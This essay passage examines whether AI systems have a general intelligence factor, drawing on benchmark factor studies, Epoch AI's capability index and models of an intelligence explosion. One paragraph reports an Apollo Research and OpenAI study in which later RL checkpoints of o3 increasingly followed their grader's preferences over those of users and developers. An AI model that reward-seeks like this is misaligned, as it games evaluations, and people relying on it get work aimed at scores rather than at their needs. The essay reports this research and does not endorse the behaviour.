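This defence is weaker for reinforcement learning on tasks that companies have selected. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, describes how developers went from scraping ever more of the web to choosing their training text carefully, and then to building environments for reinforcement learning. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, says a supply chain of companies now builds environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who called the paid expert examples behind recent models "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Engineers built expert systems by writing specialists' knowledge into programs as rules.

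Karpathy made a related complaint, quoted in *Note (2025-12-20 06:31)* (2025), that teams build training environments close to the benchmarks and "grow jaggies to cover them". This makes models' abilities uneven, with unusual strength in whatever the benchmarks happen to test.

Patel argues that if models could soon learn on the job, nobody would need to teach them Excel in advance. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because a human worker doesn't need a new training programme for every small task in every laboratory. He grants that it can be efficient to teach a common skill once and share it with every copy of a model. A company might therefore teach Excel to a good general learner because customers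 want Excel now.

Training on chosen tasks may be less likely to produce a specialist when the tasks are more varied, because variety favors general strategies over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, divided equally among ten tasks, and each task has a trick that works on no other. Each trick can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are instead divided among 1,000 tasks, each trick can earn a reward at most ten times, while a strategy that works on every task can still earn one up to 10,000 times.

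Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Similarly, in an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, a general strategy could be very rare at the start and still dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough.

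The general strategy in both cases, however, was reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

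Reward-seeking resembles the exam technique that Alexander worried about with the SAT. It could raise a model's scores on many different tests without improving its reasoning on any of them. Varied reinforcement learning can therefore produce a general skill at scoring well that isn't general intelligence, and we can't tell which of these a model has gained just from higher scores across many benchmarks.

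### Unintelligent parts

In September 2024, Alexander returned to the subject in "Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI". The title refers to Sakana, a Tokyo AI company whose system, The AI Scientist, wrote scientific papers that were not quite publishable, and to Strawberry, OpenAI's code name for its o1 model. Alexander noticed that AI kept passing milestones that people had once expected to settle whether a machine was intelligent, but nobody was convinced. One possible milestone was a single AI that could do poetry, chess, maths and music, which he thought might already exist.

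Rad Geek, in *What I'm Reading*, quotes three explanations that Alexander considered. Perhaps intelligence is unexpectedly easy to mimic, or perhaps we are too proud ever to grant it to machines. Or perhaps intelligence is "a meaningless concept", because whenever we look closely we find only search, statistics or pattern matching. Alexander endorsed all three, but when he thought about it soberly he suspected it was the last, "where we've deconstructed intelligence into unintelligent parts".

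The word "meaningless" doesn't fit the 2023 essay, which defended intelligence as a fuzzy but useful concept. Rad Geek objects to the word for much the same reason, arguing that a concept can be meaningful even if it is complex and its components lack the features of the whole. A muscle fibre can't carry a piano upstairs, but we don't doubt that some people are strong.

The idea of unintelligent parts fits the earlier essay much better. The critic on Twitter wanted to divide intelligence into capacities such as memory and planning, whereas the parts in the 2024 essay are the mechanisms that produce those capacities. One learning process could produce them all even if every step were simple arithmetic. Sutton told Patel that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they used only general principles and no human knowledge. Alexander can say that a blob consists of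 nothing cleverer than these methods and still call it intelligent. But if he meant "meaningless" literally, he could no longer say that humans are more intelligent than chimps.

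## Whether AI has one general factor, and whether an intelligence explosion needs one

The most direct objection to applying the idea of general intelligence to machines came from the LessWrong reply that compared IQ to a "football quotient". Nearly all humans have eyesight, long-term memory, language and basic control of their limbs, but an AI system may have some of these and lack others entirely.

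Suppose the football test has a written part and a physical part. Among American adults, people who know the rules probably play a little better, since many of them learned the rules by playing. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, might have scored in the 99th percentile on the written part, but it couldn't have taken the physical part. A trained monkey could have taken the physical part but not the written part. Alexander concluded that we can sensibly call GPT-4 more intelligent than GPT-2, but that asking whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car is a bad question.

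In the top comment, a reader agreed that AI systems have no g factor, with what they considered one huge exception, the amount of computation. Among humans, g correlates with reaction speed and even shooting accuracy. The commenter took this as a sign that neurons matter more than the layout of the brain, because neurons have much the same design throughout one brain but vary from person to person. Computation might play the role in AI that neuron quality plays in humans. The commenter also thought the objection had been sensible five years earlier but was becoming less so, because recent models had improved mainly by growing rather than by gaining new parts.

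The two positions are compatible, because more computation could improve every language model at everything language models do, even if we have no idea how to rank a language model against a car.

### Factor studies of language models

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard AI test) as one test in an IQ battery. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did this with 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. These factors represented comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction, and together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance.

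Models that were good at comprehension tended to be good at reasoning too; the two factors correlated at 0.51. The correlation between reasoning and next-word prediction was only 0.22, which could easily be chance with so few models. Models with extra training to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may damage another. But the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, and 29 language models is a small sample for 27 tasks.

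Studies with more models have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in humans. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and reports a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

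The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three partly to the choice of tests. A battery has to cover most of the relevant abilities for its factors to be informative. Psychologists took decades to assemble such batteries for humans, and AI may need different ones. Ilić and Gignac acknowledged that none of their tests measured spatial ability, which may have inflated their general factor. No study of language models includes a self-driving car, so these results don't answer the LessWrong objection in its strongest form.

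### A factor that may only be size

Large department stores stock more kinds of shoes and more kinds of saucepans than small ones. The two numbers would correlate strongly across a country's stores, even though stocking more shoes doesn't cause a store to stock more saucepans. Language models' scores on different skills could correlate for a similar reason. If each model learned every skill separately, from a different portion of the training text, larger models would still learn more from every portion, and their scores would rise together without any skill helping another. Most developers also train on much the same internet text, so their models are likely to have similar strengths.

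Size explains some of the factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Parameter count therefore accounts for about 29 per cent (0.54 squared) of the differences in general score, but it leaves out how much text a model learned from. Ruan and colleagues used an estimate of total training computation, which depends on both parameter count and the amount of text. Among models of different sizes within the same family, the logarithm of computation accounted for more than 90 per cent of the differences in the first component.

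Time also inflates the factor, because a 2025 model beats a 2020 model at almost everything. Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. He then fitted a trend line to each benchmark and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line for its release date. The component still accounted for 77 per cent, well above the average of 47 per cent that Shalizi got from random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A model that was above the trend on one benchmark was usually above it on the others, though this may be because it was bigger than other models released around the same time.

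Krakauer also reports signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, one component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised. But the second figure comes from only four models. When all the models in a sample score near the maximum on an easy test, the small remaining differences may be mostly noise, and correlations fall for the same reason that SAT scores correlate less among students at one college.

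A general factor that is only computation may be enough for Alexander's purposes. In the coma example, it mattered whether a doctor could remove one chemical or had to treat several organs. Computation resembles the chemical because one change, adding more of it during training, raises nearly every score. AI systems can't create computation by thinking, but they might find ways to use it better. In Ruan and colleagues' model, families of language models differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into ability. A more efficient training method could therefore raise many abilities together, even if those abilities never help one another.

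### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, uses the common factor to put models on a single scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's ability. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, which lets us compare models that took only one. The index can therefore cover long periods, even though models soon get almost everything right on any one test.

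The evidence for a single scale is that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so the benchmarks rank models similarly. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, so a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on other types almost as well as on the same type. Epoch AI warns that some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, including on benchmarks where current models do differ.

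Benchmark scores may also have a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second are good at acting as agents but bad at vision and, apparently, maths.

### Jagged ability

An index built from differences among models can hide what they have in common. Current AI has jagged ability, meaning a system can be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. A person who kept losing at a game would normally expect to improve with practice.

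The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think such profiles are a reason to give up on any single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. To turn this into a number, we would have to list all the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts and combine the results. One reasonable method might give a system 3.56, but an equally reasonable one would give it a very different score. They add that a bizarre mistake, like confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it.

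Their argument is strongest for very different minds. They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Among language models the correlations are strong, so different weightings would rank most models in a similar order. When humans are included, the order depends much more on the weights. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports this problem from an attempt to add humans to Epoch's scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single difficulty level fits both, and the paper tries four axes instead of one.

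Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale to measure it on. If they are right that every scale is arbitrary, an intelligence explosion needs a different description or argument.

### Good's argument and how fast it runs

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than we can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need to make.

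In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad says the most natural reading of Good's claim assumes a single, unambiguous concept of general intelligence. But Good's wording doesn't require one. His definition covers a list of activities, and his argument uses only one of them, designing machines. If each machine is better than the last at designing its successor, the process continues whether or not the machines also improve at other activities, such as writing poetry.

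How fast it continues is another matter. A simple model is

dI/dt = kI^p,

where I is the ability of AI systems to improve AI, k is a constant and dI/dt is the speed at which the ability grows. The exponent p measures how much each gain helps with the next, because doubling I multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p. When p is 1, doubling the ability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. Below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Above 1, every doubling takes less time than the one before it, and I becomes infinite at a definite date. Nothing real does that, so the model must fail before then, but growth could become extremely fast first.

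Suppose that I starts at 1 and k is 0.1. After five units of time, I is 1.56 if p is 0.5, 1.65 if p is 1, and 2 if p is 2. After ten units, I is 2.25 if p is 0.5 and 2.72 if p is 1, but it has gone to infinity if p is 2. The three curves are still fairly close together halfway to that point, so we may learn little from early progress about which one we are on.

Alexander's account of intelligence as a fuzzy but useful concept is consistent with any value of p. One commenter accepted most of the essay but said it showed only that AI could become more intelligent over time, not that there would be an explosion "in the scary sense". Alexander agreed, and said the closest thing he had to a "truth proof" was his earlier post about Tom Davidson's work on how quickly AI might take off.

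### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level, but he objects to the assumed rate of growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Many defenders of the explosion therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

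For an intelligence explosion, fast growth also has to last, and it often doesn't. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the human population would be infinite by 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry needed far more labour and money to keep up that pace.

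Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, so the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Chip capacity doubled every two years for 43 years. That makes about 21 doublings, or a roughly three-million-fold gain, for 18 times the research effort, so each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and the amount they did rose in proportion to chip capacity, each doubling would double the research while making the next doubling 14 per cent harder. The next doubling would then take only 57 per cent as long, which corresponds to a p of about 1.8 in the growth model.

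This calculation favors an intelligence explosion because it leaves out the factories, experiments and time that research also needs. A three-million-fold gain in hardware also isn't obviously a three-million-fold gain in intelligence. Thorstad asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for claims of that size to be true.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure p. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the size of a point on Epoch's index depends on modelling assumptions, just as going from an IQ of 115 to 130 may not be the same gain as going from 85 to 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated ability has risen linearly over time, which corresponds to a p of 0. But if we use a scale that doubles with every ten points of the old one, the same models show exponential growth, with a p of 1. It seems better to define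 an explosion by something with natural units, such as how much research AI systems complete in a month.

### An explosion with separate capacities

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that it may be possible to restate the argument without relying on general intelligence. A version with separate capacities could be "much weaker", as the tweet claimed, or only slightly weaker, depending on what happens to the capacity that improves most slowly.

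Suppose AI researchers spend half their time on engineering and half on judging which experiments are worth running. If AI makes the engineering a hundred times faster and the judging no faster, a project takes 50.5 per cent as long as before, so research goes about twice as fast. No further improvement in engineering can make it more than twice as fast.

The growth model gives a similar result if the speed of improvement depends on the weakest capacity, and judgement stays at 1 while everything else improves. The speed then stays at 0.1, and the other capacities reach 2 after ten units of time, whatever the value of p. Without this bottleneck, and with a p of 2, they would have gone to infinity by then. If one essential capacity can't improve, the tweeter's "much weaker" is fair.

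If the lagging capacity rises with the rest, though, the list behaves much like a single quantity and little changes. The strong correlations between language models' scores on different tests are some evidence for this. But factor studies will miss a weakness that every model shares, which is the kind that could hold up an explosion. If every model fails a test, their scores on it don't differ, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. AI developers might still fix such a weakness by working on it directly, and they have a strong incentive to do so once it limits everything else.

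Judgement about research looks like a real example. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, were bad at abandoning failed approaches and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs. Two papers are a small sample, but we should expect this pattern if engineering has advanced faster than judgement.

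AI has proved famous conjectures, so a general lack of inventiveness is probably not the explanation. A mathematician can check a proof as soon as it is finished, but a promising idea for improving AI may take many expensive experiments to test.
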